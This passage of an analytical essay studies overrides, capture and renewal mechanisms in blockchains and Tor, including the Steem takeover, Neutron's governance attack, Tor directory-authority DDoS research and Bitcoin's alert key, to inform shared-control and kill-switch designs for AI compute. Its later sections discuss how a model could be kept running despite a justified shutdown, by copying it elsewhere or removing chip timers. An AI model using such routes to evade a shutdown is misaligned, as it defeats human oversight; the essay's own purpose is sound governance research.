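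The share of coins at risk is the explanation that best fits the Ethereum cases. Users agreed to an override in 2016, when 15% of all coins were at risk, and every later request concerned less than 1%. But in 2016 Ethereum was also only a year old, its founder had more influence, and people had not yet seen the network split in two. Any of these differences could have produced the same results, and there are too few cases to tell which did.

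Smaller networks can be overridden without a large loss. Polygon's block producers froze well under 1% of the network's coins a day or so after the Binance theft, which they could do because there were few of them. This suggests that the number of people who must agree matters as much as the size of the loss. A handful of AI custodians might therefore agree to a stop more readily than Ethereum's users would, although they would also be easier to pressure.

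### Bitcoins that a quantum computer could steal

Bitcoin's users may soon have to decide what to do about a much larger share of its coins. Spending a bitcoin requires a signature made with a private key, which the network checks against a matching public key. An ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public one in any useful time, but a powerful enough quantum computer could. The public keys of at least a quarter of all bitcoins are already visible on the ledger, including those of about a million coins that probably belong to Bitcoin's unknown creator, Satoshi Nakamoto.

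In July 2025 Jameson Lopp and several other Bitcoin developers proposed a freeze in stages. Three years after the plan took effect, the software would stop accepting payments into vulnerable types of account. Two years after that, it would reject the old signatures, freezing coins that people hadn't moved to safer accounts. A possible last stage would let owners recover frozen coins by proving that they know the secret phrase their wallet used to generate its keys.

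This would be a soft fork. It also avoids the flaw that ruined Ethereum's freeze in 2016, because Bitcoin's software can identify a payment's signature type without first running an unknown program.

Supporters argue that the vulnerable coins will otherwise go to whoever first builds a machine that can steal them, and that the thief could sell enough to ruin everyone else's savings. Opponents reply that Bitcoin owners were promised that nobody could take away their right to spend, and that some owners are in prison, ill or not following the news. They consider theft bad luck, whereas a rule change would be a decision by other users to take the coins away. A compromise called Hourglass would leave the oldest vulnerable coins spendable but limit how many could move in each block, so that a thief couldn't sell them all at once.

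If Bitcoin's users approved a freeze, it would show that the users of an old and valuable network can agree on an override when the stakes are high enough and they have years to prepare. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the freeze would affect innocent owners before any theft had taken place. People who reject it might still agree to take coins back from a thief.

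## How concentrated control is, and what happened when someone took it

Three mining pools find more than half of Bitcoin's blocks, so their operators could together decide which payments go through. The smallest number of parties who could together block or control a network is called its Nakamoto coefficient, and Bitcoin's is three. A low coefficient makes a network easier both to override and to capture.

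### How to calculate the coefficient

Srinivasan and Lee introduced the measure in 2017, according to *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025). The coefficient is the smallest number of parties whose combined share is enough for control, which the paper sets at 51%. The table shows the calculation, adding shares from largest to smallest, with a week of figures from the mining-data site Hashrate Index, from about the start of October 2026.

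| Pool | Share of blocks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 26.59% | 26.59% |
| AntPool | 21.03% | 47.62% |
| F2Pool | 16.37% | 63.99% |
| ViaBTC | 9.82% | 73.81% |
| SpiderPool | 7.04% | 80.85% |

It takes the three largest pools to pass 51%, so the coefficient is three. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* also reported three in mid-2026, whether it counted the last week, month, quarter or year. But the two largest pools were only a few percentage points short of the share that would lower the coefficient to two, and in a sample of about 1,000 blocks, luck alone can shift their combined share by a point or two.

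Even a group with less than half of the mining power can attack the network by secretly building its own version of the latest blocks and hoping to get ahead. HackerNoon's *Bitcoin Mining's Centralization Threat* gives a pool with 40% of the power about a 50% chance of "mining six consecutive blocks", but the chance of finding six in a row is well under 1%. The 50% figure is the chance of eventually replacing six blocks that others have already built on.

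On a blockchain where validators vote, a third of the votes can block a decision, so the coefficient for stopping the network is lower than the one for controlling it. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) counts the fewest validators who together hold a third of the stake, then divides by the total number of validators so that readers can compare large and small networks. No large network can score much above 33% on this measure, because even when all validators hold equal stakes, a third of them hold a third of the total. A score of 30% is therefore excellent, but it looks poor in the paper, which treats a result near 100% as a sign of strong decentralisation.

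D-Central also calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge competition and which can give a very different impression of the same data. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Bitcoin's pools scored 1,491, about the same as seven equal companies would, and D-Central labels this "unconcentrated". That label may be fair for a market in which customers only worry about prices, but it is less reassuring when certain groups of three pools could block everyone's payments.

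The coefficient also ignores everybody outside the controlling group. If three pools have 64% of the mining power, the coefficient is three whether the other 36% belongs to one company or to ten thousand hobbyists, though the hobbyists would be much harder to buy out. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* points out that the coefficient only makes sense where a threshold exists. Five companies together owned 71% of tracked AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest four must have had at least four fifths of that, or 57%, so the coefficient for AI compute was four at most. But owning half of the world's AI chips doesn't give a company power over the other half, so the coefficient would only matter if the owners joined an arrangement in which a majority could bind everyone.

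### Separate names with one operator

Counts of the separate parties running a network are often too high. For example, a staking company may run thousands of Ethereum validators from one office, and one operator can run several THORChain nodes.

Researchers can detect this in Bitcoin by comparing the templates that mining pools send their miners. A template is a draft of the next block with a list of payments already chosen. Some small pools appear to pass on a larger pool's template under their own name, a practice called proxy pooling. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools*, the pseudonymous analyst b10c (2024) collected the short digital fingerprints that summarise each pool's list and scored how closely they matched. Some similarity is natural, since every pool wants the payments with the highest fees. A stronger clue to proxy pooling was that several pools sometimes moved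 the same payments up the list as AntPool did, for no visible reason.

*Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) assumes that AntPool's group includes Poolin, Braiins, Binance Pool, SecPool and several others. On that assumption, AntPool's group and Foundry each had more than 30% of the mining power in April 2025, together a majority, so the coefficient was two. By b10c's index, mining was briefly at its least centralised in May 2017 and has become steadily more centralised since 2023.

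If SecPool still belonged to the group in October 2026, its 4.17% would have raised the combined share of AntPool and Foundry to 51.79%, and the coefficient would again have been two. The same grouping gives about 54% with the shares in Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, from earlier in 2026. These results depend on a list of affiliates that was more than a year old and was partly guesswork from the start.

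Pool operators' control can also be overstated. They choose which payments to include, but most of the machines belong to other people, who can switch pools if they dislike what theirs is doing. An operator's control may therefore last only until the members notice, so blocking a payment for an afternoon would probably be easier than blocking it for a year.

The machines are also subject to governments. The United States had 37.4% of Bitcoin's mining power in spring 2026, Russia 16.9% and China 12%, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026). If we count countries instead of pools, the coefficient is two. The American and Russian governments seem unlikely to cooperate on this, and either would have to do a lot of work to find every machine.

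Control can be concentrated in several places at once. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023) extends Srinivasan's list of six subsystems to twelve, and follows his principle that a blockchain is only as decentralised as its least decentralised part. Suppose 100 validators have 100 different owners, but 40 rent their computers from the same cloud company. The company can stop the network from reaching a two-thirds quorum by closing those accounts, so the coefficient for hosting is one. The principle works well for stopping a network, since one broken part is enough, but it overstates how easy a network is to seize. To approve a block, the cloud company would still need another 27 validators and would have to obtain its customers' signing keys.

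Software is another such part, but slow updates offer some protection. Version 28 of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running Bitcoin, came out in October 2024. According to b10c's *Bitcoin Core versions run by mining pools* (2025), ViaBTC took about four months to install it, and Foundry, F2Pool and AntPool waited until May or June 2025, when version 29 was already out. b10c had heard that some pools lag on purpose. A hostile update would have had to go unnoticed for months to reach most of the mining power. The validators of the Cosmos Hub, by contrast, took only hours to install a program they couldn't inspect. Slow updating would also delay an emergency repair.

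### Steem's buyer and the exchanges

Steem is a blockchain that pays people in its own coin for writing and rating blog posts, mostly on the website Steemit. Holders who lock up their coins elect its 20 main validators, called witnesses. Each holder can vote for up to 30 witnesses, and the full weight of their locked-up coins counts toward each one, so the group of voters with the most locked-up coins can choose all 20.

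*Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had already found that the same witnesses tended to keep their seats and that a few large holders might control them. Most of the leading witnesses and voters also had financial dealings with one another.

On 14 February 2020, Steemit's chairman announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of another blockchain, Tron. The sale gave Sun about 30% of all STEEM, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on organisations governed by token votes. One user said the company had always described these coins as a fund for attracting new members and building the community. Ten days after the sale, the witnesses installed a soft fork that stopped Sun's coins from voting.

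The freeze lasted a week. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up more than 42 million STEEM, including their customers' coins, and used the votes those coins carried to support Sun. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that these votes replaced all 20 witnesses with ones chosen by Steemit and Tron, and that a hard fork restored voting rights to Sun's own coins. Steemit called the freeze "criminal and illegal" and said it would return control to the community in four to six weeks.

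Binance's Changpeng Zhao said he had approved the change because he thought it was a routine upgrade, and that Binance had not been paid for it. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes the next day, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Users organised a voting rally that put six former witnesses back in the top 20, according to *The Steem News @ 3 March 2020* (2020). But one day of the exchanges' support had been enough to give Sun lasting control, because by then he could vote with his own 30%.

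The blog DSHR (2020) called this a 51% attack, but Buterin's phrase, a "de facto bribe attack", describes it better. Customers had left their coins with the exchanges for convenience, which gave the exchanges the voting rights. The exchanges could then vote without consulting the customers, though they had much less to lose if the coin's price fell. Locked coins also took 13 weeks to withdraw, so customers might have had to wait until June for their money if Steemit had not promised another hard fork to shorten the delay.

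Later in March, opponents of the takeover copied the ledger, the posts and the software to a new network called Hive. They left out the coins Sun had bought, so he had no block of votes there. In May, Steem's new witnesses used a hard fork to take coins from several dozen accounts, many of them held by supporters of Hive.

Each side described its own action as self-defence and the other's as theft. The first freeze is the easiest to defend, because it left the coins in Sun's account and removed only his votes. But it probably made things worse, because Sun could tell the exchanges that somebody had disabled property he had just paid for, and ask them to help him get it back.

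### Bitcoin's users refuse to follow the miners

Bitcoin's companies and miners tried something similar in 2017 and failed, although they started with far more support. Users had argued for almost three years over how many payments should fit in a block. In May 2017, a group of companies signed a compromise, the New York Agreement, initiated by Barry Silbert of the investment firm Digital Currency Group.

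Brave New Coin's *Segwit2x, 'The New York Agreement'* lists the agreement's claimed support as 58 companies in 22 countries and 83.28% of the mining power. Under the plan, SegWit2x, the companies would first activate SegWit, a soft fork that made more room in each block. According to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'*, they lowered the support needed for activation to 80% of the mining power. A hard fork would then raise the block size limit from one megabyte to two.

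SegWit took effect in August. The hard fork was due in mid-November, and the volunteers who maintained Bitcoin Core opposed it. Roberts (2017), in *Bitcoin Price Goes Bananas as Currency Avoids Split*, reported that many longtime developers called the plan a corporate takeover. Morris (2017), in *Bitcoin's Big Compromise Is Unravelling*, reported that in mid-October more than 85% of miners still said they would adopt the plan, even though the large pool F2Pool had just pulled out. Morris expected the original Bitcoin to be left with "a thin sliver" of its mining power.

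On 8 November six of the organisers called off the fork, saying they hadn't built enough agreement and didn't want to divide the community. More and more signatories had been leaving, and developers, user groups, public polls and futures markets all showed little support, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *NO2X*. Bitcoin's price rose nearly 10% in a day.

One group, bitPico, announced that it would go ahead anyway and claimed to control 30% of the mining power. De Luigi (2017), in *Segwit2x Final Steps*, replied that without the pools of Jihan Wu, one of the six organisers, the plan had less than 51% of it. The attempt produced no significant network.

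The miners' majority could not make users accept larger blocks, because users' existing software would have rejected them however much computing power went into them. Miners would have earned coins that existed only on a network most users hadn't joined. On 17 November, futures traders valued the planned network's coin at $225 (Shen, 2017, *Bitcoin Just Surged Past $8,000*), less than 3% of the price of a bitcoin. Even before the suspension, it had traded no higher than about $1,253. Coinbase said it would probably not let customers trade the new coin, so miners would have had trouble selling it at any price. The 85% also came from statements of intent, which miners could freely make and withdraw.

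This is good evidence that miners can't impose new rules on users who refuse them. It is much weaker evidence that users could stop miners from blocking payments, because users' software would accept blocks with some payments missing. The organisers of SegWit2x also wanted Bitcoin to succeed, and most had invested heavily in it, so a fall in its price would have hurt them. That risk would not deter a government that wanted to damage Bitcoin.

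### Buying control of a neglected network

Neutron, the network whose capture led the Cosmos Hub to halt in September 2026, had gone into maintenance that June, meaning its developers had stopped adding to it. Its voting tokens were cheap by then, but applications on it still held millions of dollars. Someone exploited this gap on 22 September. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, reports that the attacker spent $20,200 on tokens and used them to pass a proposal that gave the attacker control of two applications, Astroport and Drop.

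The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", according to Protos. The contracts held $9.5 million, about 470 times what the votes had cost. Before the two networks halted, the attacker moved $1.8 million of it to Ethereum, about 90 times the cost of the votes. White adds that the Hub's validators then moved about 1.73 million ATOM from the attacker's account to one that several validator companies control jointly.

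Neutron's software worked, and the token vote ran as its designers had intended, except that most of the honest voters had apparently lost interest. A Nakamoto coefficient would not have revealed the risk, because it measures how votes are distributed today and leaves out how much it would cost a newcomer to buy them. That cost has to be compared with the value of everything the votes can control.

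The same gap has attracted other buyers. In March 2026 an attacker spent about $1,800 on voting tokens of the lending service Moonwell and proposed taking control of contracts holding roughly $1.08 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026). The target was also an old, abandoned part of the service. While voting was still open, 68% of the votes were against the proposal, but Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack* reports fears that the attacker was holding back more tokens for the last minute. In August the lending service Term Finance lost about $8.5 million to someone who had bought a controlling share of a token with few holders, according to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* (2026). An attacker doesn't always need a majority, and *SoK* records that 4% of the tokens were enough to pass a hostile proposal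 at Yuan Finance in 2021.

These were small or neglected projects, and half of all ether would cost far more than $20,000. But arrangements for joint control tend to last longer than the interest of the people who set them up. If custodians of AI compute could sell their shares of control, a buyer might make a low offer to one in financial trouble after the others had stopped paying attention. Requiring the others to approve any transfer would help, but only if they still reviewed the requests.

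### Can a captor use the power to override?

Some people object to emergency powers altogether, because whoever captures a network gets those powers too. The Steem and Neutron cases both support this objection. On Steem, the first witnesses used their seats to freeze Sun's coins. A week later Sun's side held those seats and undid the freeze, and in May the new witnesses took coins from their opponents. On Neutron, the attacker needed only a vote that can hand an application to a new controller, a power that could also be useful for repairing the application in an emergency. Abuse also occurs outside the famous cases. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,348 token-governed organisations on nine blockchains that found backdoors in their contracts and malicious proposals.

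SegWit2x doesn't fit the objection. Its backers had most of the mining power but couldn't use it to change the rules, because the change required every user to install new software. A captor can immediately use an override that works on everybody automatically, but has to persuade people to use one that they must adopt one by one, just as an honest group would. The drawback of requiring adoption is that persuasion is slow.

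Some Moonwell users wanted the holders of a separate emergency power, the "Break Glass Guardian", to use it against the person buying votes. An override held by a separate group can protect a system from capture, though that group becomes another target, like Arbitrum's council. A guardian that can only cancel a proposal is less dangerous than one that can move money. Clear criteria for intervening may also help. After Gnosis's reversal, Elem Oghenekaro proposed in January 2026 that its token holders agree on thresholds and a scoring system in advance. Such criteria won't stop a captor who ignores them, but they make it easier for everyone else to see that something is wrong.

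### When people can leave with a copy

The usual reply is that users can copy the network and leave, so whoever takes control ends up with a network nobody wants to use. Hive, a copy of Steem, is the best example. The balances, posts and program code its founders needed were all public, and copying them took nothing away from those who stayed. The founders could also choose whose coins not to copy. Enough witnesses, developers and writers moved together to make the new network worth joining. Those who moved lost the Steemit website and its name, and Steem kept running under its new management.

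The possibility of leaving can also give people leverage before anyone leaves. Sun met about 18 of the leading witnesses the day after he replaced them, which he had little reason to do if he thought they had nowhere to go. Bitcoin users didn't have to move, because they kept their old software and the organisers of SegWit2x would have been the ones starting a new network.

Copying the ledger would not have helped the victims on Neutron. Some of the stolen property was ATOM, which exists on the Cosmos Hub, and Neutron's ledger only recorded claims to it. A copy of Neutron would have contained a second set of claims to the same coins. Stablecoins have the same problem, because the issuer will pay each dollar only once and can choose which copy of the ledger to honour. The attack was also too fast for a copy to help. Hive's founders took more than two weeks to prepare their copy, and Neutron's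 attacker had moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before the pause.

Leaving is also harder for people who hold their coins through someone else, such as an exchange. People who kept their Steem coins on exchanges couldn't use them to join the protest once the exchanges had locked them up for voting. Customers also receive coins on a new network only if their exchange decides to hand them over.

This remedy would work poorly for AI compute, because nobody can copy a building full of chips. If one custodian seized a shared data centre, the others could leave with the program code and perhaps a copy of the model, but they would need other machines to run it on. The captor would lose very little, because the data centre would work equally well without them. On Steem, the users who left took away much of what Sun had paid for.

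Custodians who could take a model elsewhere could also escape a justified shutdown, much as the users of Ethereum Classic escaped the 2016 reversal. A designer who wants shutdowns to work has to make leaving difficult, and then needs some other protection against capture. Keys that can only stop the machines would provide some, because someone who stole enough of them could hold the data centre to ransom but couldn't use it to train a model.

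## Tor and other networks that stop unless they are renewed

Tor would stop working in a little over a day if five of its directory authorities stopped signing. Ethereum and Zcash also ran for years on software that would slow down or shut down unless people kept replacing it. Tor's default protects users from outdated information, and the other two pushed people to upgrade. None was meant as an emergency switch, but they show how a system behaves when it needs regular permission to continue.

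### Tor's hourly vote

Nine authorities took part in Tor's vote in mid-October 2026, according to nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (2026). Three were in the United States, two in Germany, and one each in Austria, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden. On 16 November, the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* (2026) listed eight, with the American authority bastet missing. A majority is five in either case. The Tor software comes with a list of authorities, which users can change, but the Tor Project discourages this in its specification because it would divide users into groups that an attacker could tell apart.

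*Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the authorities produce a new list of relays every hour, in four rounds of 150 seconds. Before the rounds for a noon list begin, each relay sends the authorities a signed description of itself, and each authority tries to connect to the relays. At 11:50 every authority sends the others its vote, which contains the relays it knows about and its assessment of each. At 11:52:30 it requests any votes it still lacks, and from then on it refuses late deliveries, because authorities that counted different votes would produce different lists. At 11:55 each authority works out the result by the same fixed rules, signs it and sends the signature to the others. At 11:57:30 it starts collecting missing signatures, and the list takes effect at noon if a majority of the authorities have signed it.

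A relay gets onto the list only if more than half of all authorities include it, according to the Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes*. Absent authorities count towards the total, so if only six of the nine vote, five of those six have to agree. Most users download the finished list from relays that keep copies. Each of these relays fetches the new list at a random time so that they don't all contact the authorities at once, according to the Tor Project's *Directory cache operation*.

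The noon list is the newest one until one o'clock and is valid until three. If every later vote fails, users' software keeps looking for a newer list but can use the old one for 24 hours after it expires. At three o'clock the next afternoon, 27 hours after the last successful vote, the software drops the old list and can no longer connect.

Tor therefore needs signatures from five of its nine authorities to run, and five refusals stop it. The 24 extra hours protect users from a temporary fault, but they would also delay a deliberate stop. If the authorities refused to sign because they found that Tor was endangering its users, people could keep using it for more than a day.

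Each authority also has to renew the key it signs lists with, which lasts three to twelve months. It certifies that key with a long-term key that it keeps encrypted or offline. On 28 May 2026 an automatic notice from the Tor Project (2026) warned that the certificate of the authority faravahar would expire on the morning of the 30th. Faravahar's current certificate runs until the evening of 29 May 2027. If that certificate lasts twelve months, the operator made it about 13 hours before the old one expired. If the operator had missed the deadline, Tor would have lost only one of its nine votes.

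### Expelling relays

The authorities can expel a relay by leaving it off the list, which is Tor's closest equivalent to a freeze. Users' software then stops choosing the relay, so nobody has to find the machine or its owner.

The Tor Project's staff propose which relays to remove and the authorities approve the removals, according to the project's *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*. At the end of October 2021, an anonymous user's tip led them to a group of relays later called KAX17, which had operated since at least 2017. They removed the group without learning who ran it or why. At one point, a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through one of its relays, a 35% chance of passing through one in the middle and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one. Someone who controls both the first and last relay can work out which user is visiting which website. If the first and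 last figures applied at the same time and the choices were independent, KAX17 could have done this for about one connection in 125.

The authorities could expel KAX17 quickly once they knew about it, but finding it took about four years. Expulsion also doesn't stop the same people from coming back. In an earlier case, similar relays appeared as soon as the authorities rejected the first ones, and the authorities had to reject those too.

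Harmful relays can also belong to honest people. On 2 October 2026 a researcher using the name Kaba noticed someone intercepting a login made through Tor. Kaba then scanned about 3,000 exit relays, the last in the chain, and found 333 that were redirecting logins to servers that could steal passwords, according to CNews' *Хакеры захватили сотни серверов браузера Tor ради кражи паролей* (2026). Public records showed that suspicious settings had appeared on 377 relays linked to 59 operators between 1 and 4 October. At their peak, these relays provided about 7.46% of Tor's exit capacity. Several operators told the Tor Project that hackers had broken into their servers.

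According to the analysis of those records, matching settings don't prove a break-in. At least 44 of the 377 relays were not among Kaba's 333. Expelling every relay with those settings might therefore have cut off some harmless ones, but waiting for proof would have left people's passwords exposed. Expelling a relay by mistake does little damage on Tor, because thousands of others can take over. Custodians of AI compute could do much more harm by mistakenly cutting off a customer.

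The authorities don't always agree on which relays are harmful. They can also mark a relay as a bad exit, so that users' software doesn't leave the network through it. A relay receives the mark only if more than half of the authorities that vote on bad exits agree. The notice of 28 May lists three relays that moria1 and gabelmoo had marked but longclaw and faravahar had not, so these relays didn't receive it. Disagreements like this suggest that the operators exercise some judgement, even though their computers do the hourly voting.

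Five dishonest authorities would form a majority and could list only relays that belonged to one owner, who could then follow every user from one end of the network to the other. Tor's signing keys, like those of Arbitrum's council, therefore give a majority much more power than it needs to stop the network.

### Seizing or overloading five authorities

On 19 December 2014 the Tor Project, citing a source it didn't name, warned that someone might try to disable the network within days by seizing directory authorities. *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network* (arma, 2014) assured users that the system had enough redundancy to keep them anonymous even during an attack. Soon afterwards, the operator of a large group of exit relays reported that somebody might have physically interfered with his servers. But *Tor Weekly News* (harmony, 2014) reported that by the end of the month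 no seizure had taken place and Tor had worked normally throughout.

Stopping the vote would have required seizing five authorities. Three of the nine are American and two are German, so those two governments working together could disconnect a majority. If they also extracted the signing keys, they could publish a false list. Because the long-term keys are kept offline, this could last only until the stolen keys expired, within a year. The Tor Project could release software with a new set of authorities much sooner.

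Attackers may be able to stop the vote by flooding authorities with traffic, without seizing anything. Luo and colleagues built a test network with nine simulated authorities and flooded five of them during the first five minutes of the vote. The other four had only their own votes, one short of the five they needed, and produced no list. From the prices of attack services for hire, the researchers estimated that disrupting the real vote would cost as little as $53.28 a month, or about seven cents per failed vote if that covers every hourly vote in a 30-day month.

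Luo and colleagues describe the list as unusable after three hours, but the Tor Project's specification lets users' software keep using it for another day. An attacker would therefore have to spoil 27 hourly votes in a row to disconnect everyone, which would still cost only about $2 at seven cents each. The price is an estimate, and a simulation can't show how the operators would respond during those 27 hours. They could block some of the traffic or move to better connections, but the attack would only need to run for five minutes in each hour.

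In January 2021 attackers using many addresses repeatedly requested the list. Traffic at one authority rose above 400 megabits a second, and for several hours it couldn't produce a new list. During one failed vote, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd pointed out that Tor is centralised and that knocking out half a dozen authorities would shut it down. He added that the network would take a while to fail, which gives the operators time to repair it.

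An ordinary mistake can also put more load on the authorities. In May 2026, two new versions of Tor came out without the list of fallback relays from which new users normally get their first directory. All new installations had to contact the authorities instead, according to the announcement of the corrected versions, *Tor stable 0.4.8.25 and 0.4.9.8* (David, 2026). *Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers were flooding Tor's relays in November 2026. Tor had 9,414 relays running in the middle of that month, so flooding them all would take much more traffic than flooding five authorities.

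An earlier study led by Luo had found a different weakness in the vote, which let a dishonest authority send conflicting votes to other authorities so that they calculated different results. The study proposed a fix, but both the fix and the existing procedure assume that messages arrive within 150 seconds. Allowing more time would not help much, since an attacker could continue for longer and the information about relays would be older by the time the list came out. Restarting the vote until it succeeded would be risky, because some authorities might accept the result of one attempt while others accepted the result of a later one.

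Luo and colleagues propose a voting scheme from the same family as Castro and Liskov's. It waits for as long as messages are delayed and finishes once the connections recover. Their prototype added only seconds to the ten-minute procedure and kept working on connections as slow as 10 megabits a second, where the other two schemes failed. But the new scheme tolerates only two faulty authorities out of nine, while the existing one tolerates four in theory. The proposal would make brief attacks from outside less effective, but it would also make a strike easier, because three authorities could prevent a new list by staying silent.

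The researchers told the Tor Project about the attack on 30 December 2024 and had received no direct reply by the time they published. The project planned to deal with the remaining weaknesses of this kind in Arti, a rewrite of Tor in another programming language, but Arti did not yet include software for directory authorities.

### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

In 2015, Ethereum's developers added a much slower stop called the "difficulty bomb", which would gradually make mining too slow to be useful. They planned to replace miners with validators and wanted to prevent miners from keeping the old system going.

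The bomb added difficulty to the mining puzzle, and the added amount doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every 16 days at the usual 14 seconds a block. It was too small to notice at first, but ten doublings made it about a thousand times larger. By early October 2017, blocks were taking about 30 seconds. Because the rule counted blocks, slower blocks also delayed the next doubling. Ethereum would have become steadily less usable rather than stopping at a particular moment.

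Validators were not ready in time, so the developers postponed the bomb with a hard fork in October 2017. They postponed it again in February 2019, January 2020, August 2021, December 2021 and June 2022. The January 2020 fork came less than four weeks after another upgrade, because the developers had misjudged when the slowdown would begin. Validators finally replaced miners in September 2022.

People who refuse a hard fork can normally keep a working network, as Ethereum Classic's users did in 2016. The bomb took away that option, because anyone who refused a postponement stayed on a network that was slowing down. But they could still write their own hard fork. Ethereum Classic inherited the bomb, and its developers postponed it in January 2017 and removed it in 2018. A timer in public software therefore can't stop people who are determined to continue, but they do have to organise and act.

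### Zcash's expiring software

Each version of zcashd, for years the main program for running the Zcash network, shut itself down about 16 weeks after its release. The developers gave each version a block number at which it would stop, and operators had to install a newer version before then. Because old versions stopped running, the developers could fix flaws and change the rules without leaving forgetful operators on a separate network.

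An operator who forgot to update lost only their own connection. But if the publisher, the Electric Coin Company, had released nothing for four months, every unmodified copy would have stopped. Anyone who could edit the program could have prevented this by raising the block number at which it stopped.

Tor's developers used a similar method when they announced in June 2026 that versions 0.4.8 and older would stop working on the network from 1 September, according to Root.cz's *Končí podpora pro starší Tor 0.4.8 napsaný v C* (2026). The Tor Project's *Tor 0.4.9.5 stable* describes a setting that lets authorities raise the minimum version they accept from relays without waiting for a new release.

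Requiring an update gives its publisher more power than requiring a signature does, because an update can change what the machine does, while a signature only lets it continue. Zcash's operators took the risk of an unwanted change every few months, but they could read the new code first. The Cosmos Hub's validators could not do so in November 2026.

### Bitcoin's alert key

Bitcoin's alert key, by contrast, had an effect only when somebody used it. Satoshi Nakamoto added it in a hurry after someone created counterfeit coins in August 2010. Anyone who had the key could send a signed warning to every user whose software supported alerts. Nakamoto never sent one. Developers first used the key in February 2012, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system*, and later used it to warn users about accidental splits in the network.

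There was only one key, and everyone who needed it received a copy. *alert retirement* (2016), the notice announcing the system's end, explains that nobody could take the key back from developers who had left the project, or tell which holder had sent a message. Some people feared that Japanese police had obtained a copy in 2014 from Mark Karpelès, the head of the exchange Mt. Gox. CoinDesk's *what happened when a secret bitcoin key went public* adds that the original list of holders was secret, so users didn't know whom they were trusting.

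A Bitcoin alert was officially just a message, but a few businesses had probably set their systems to shut down whenever one arrived, according to the bitcoin-dev mailing list's *Completing the retirement of the alert system*. If so, anyone with the alert key could have interrupted those businesses. A warning system can therefore become a way to shut systems down without anyone deciding who should have that power.

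Retiring the key took 20 months. The developers announced the plan in November 2016 and sent a final alert on 19 January 2017. It displayed "Alert Key Compromised" and had the highest possible sequence number, so no later alert could replace it. They had planned to publish the key soon afterwards, but *Alert System Retirement* (2016) records that older software had flaws that someone with the key could exploit, so they waited until 3 July 2018. Publishing the key made it worthless because anyone could then sign a message with it, and a signature no longer showed who had sent the message.

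Tor's separate keys avoid several of these problems. Anyone can see which authorities signed a list, and a stolen or forgotten signing key expires within a year. AI custodians would have good reason to use separate, expiring keys too, and to agree beforehand how to remove a custodian who leaves.

### Renewal as a decision

| Device | What happens if nobody acts | Who has the power | How users can escape |
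|---|---|---|---|
| Tor's hourly list | Users lose the network after 27 hours | Any five of nine authorities | Software that names other authorities |
| Ethereum's difficulty bomb | Blocks become steadily slower | Developers and the operators who install their software | A hard fork that removes the bomb |
| Zcash's expiring software | Each copy stops about 16 weeks after release | The software's publisher | An edited copy |
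| Bitcoin's alert key | Nothing | Anyone with a copy of the key | Software that ignores alerts |

Renewal on Tor is routine. The authorities' computers vote every hour without anybody reviewing each list, so an operator who wanted to withhold a signature would have to step in and switch something off. The yearly certificate needs a person's attention, but the notice to faravahar's operator suggests that even this is mostly a matter of remembering a date.

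The difficulty bomb forced people to decide each time, because every operator had to install new software. They chose to postpone it all six times. The deadline may have kept software up to date and the planned change on the agenda, but the threat became less convincing each time because everybody expected another postponement. Letting the bomb go off would also have hurt everyone who used Ethereum, so the developers had little choice. A group is more likely to consider refusing a renewal if it can survive the resulting stop.

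None of these groups is known to have withheld a renewal because it thought its network had become dangerous, so there is no example of a justified refusal to learn from. Requiring each custodian to check specific evidence before signing, such as a report on what the machines have been running, could make refusal more likely. People can't do that every hour. Some proposals for AI chips would require weekly signatures, which would allow time for a review but could delay the effect of a refusal by almost a week.

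Refusals also need to be hard to get around. If five Tor authorities refused to renew the network, the other four could publish software that named new authorities, and users might well install it because they want Tor to work. An owner of AI chips who removed the timer would not need to persuade any users to switch.

An attacker who blocks renewal can shut down the network without controlling any of its machines. A government could do this to silence Tor's users. On AI compute, a competitor or blackmailer could use the same attack to idle expensive chips, though it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to keep a dangerous model running. After repeated false stops, the chips' owners would probably demand a longer grace period, which would also let the chips run for longer after a justified refusal to renew.

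## What courts, police and governments achieved from outside

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in 2021 affected about half of the world's mining power, but six months after the low point the total was almost back to its old level. In 2010 an American court ordered the company behind the file-sharing program LimeWire to disable it. Copies of the program still worked, yet the number of Americans who shared music online fell by about a quarter in three months. These attempts are natural experiments, because researchers can compare how much people used a network before and after each one, but the comparisons are rough because nobody can observe what would have happened without the attempt.

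### File sharing after the courts stepped in

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs directly from one another's computers, but the company's own servers kept the index of who had which song. American courts ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs out of the index, and the company closed the service in July 2001. The songs were still on millions of computers, but nobody could find them through Napster any more.

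Grokster, a later service, had no such index. Its users' computers passed search requests among themselves, and the company argued that it couldn't control what people copied. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that anyone who distributes a program and encourages people to infringe copyright with it is liable for their infringement. Grokster closed that November. The lack of a central index made the network harder to switch off, but it didn't protect the company, because the ruling depended on whether the company intended its customers to infringe.

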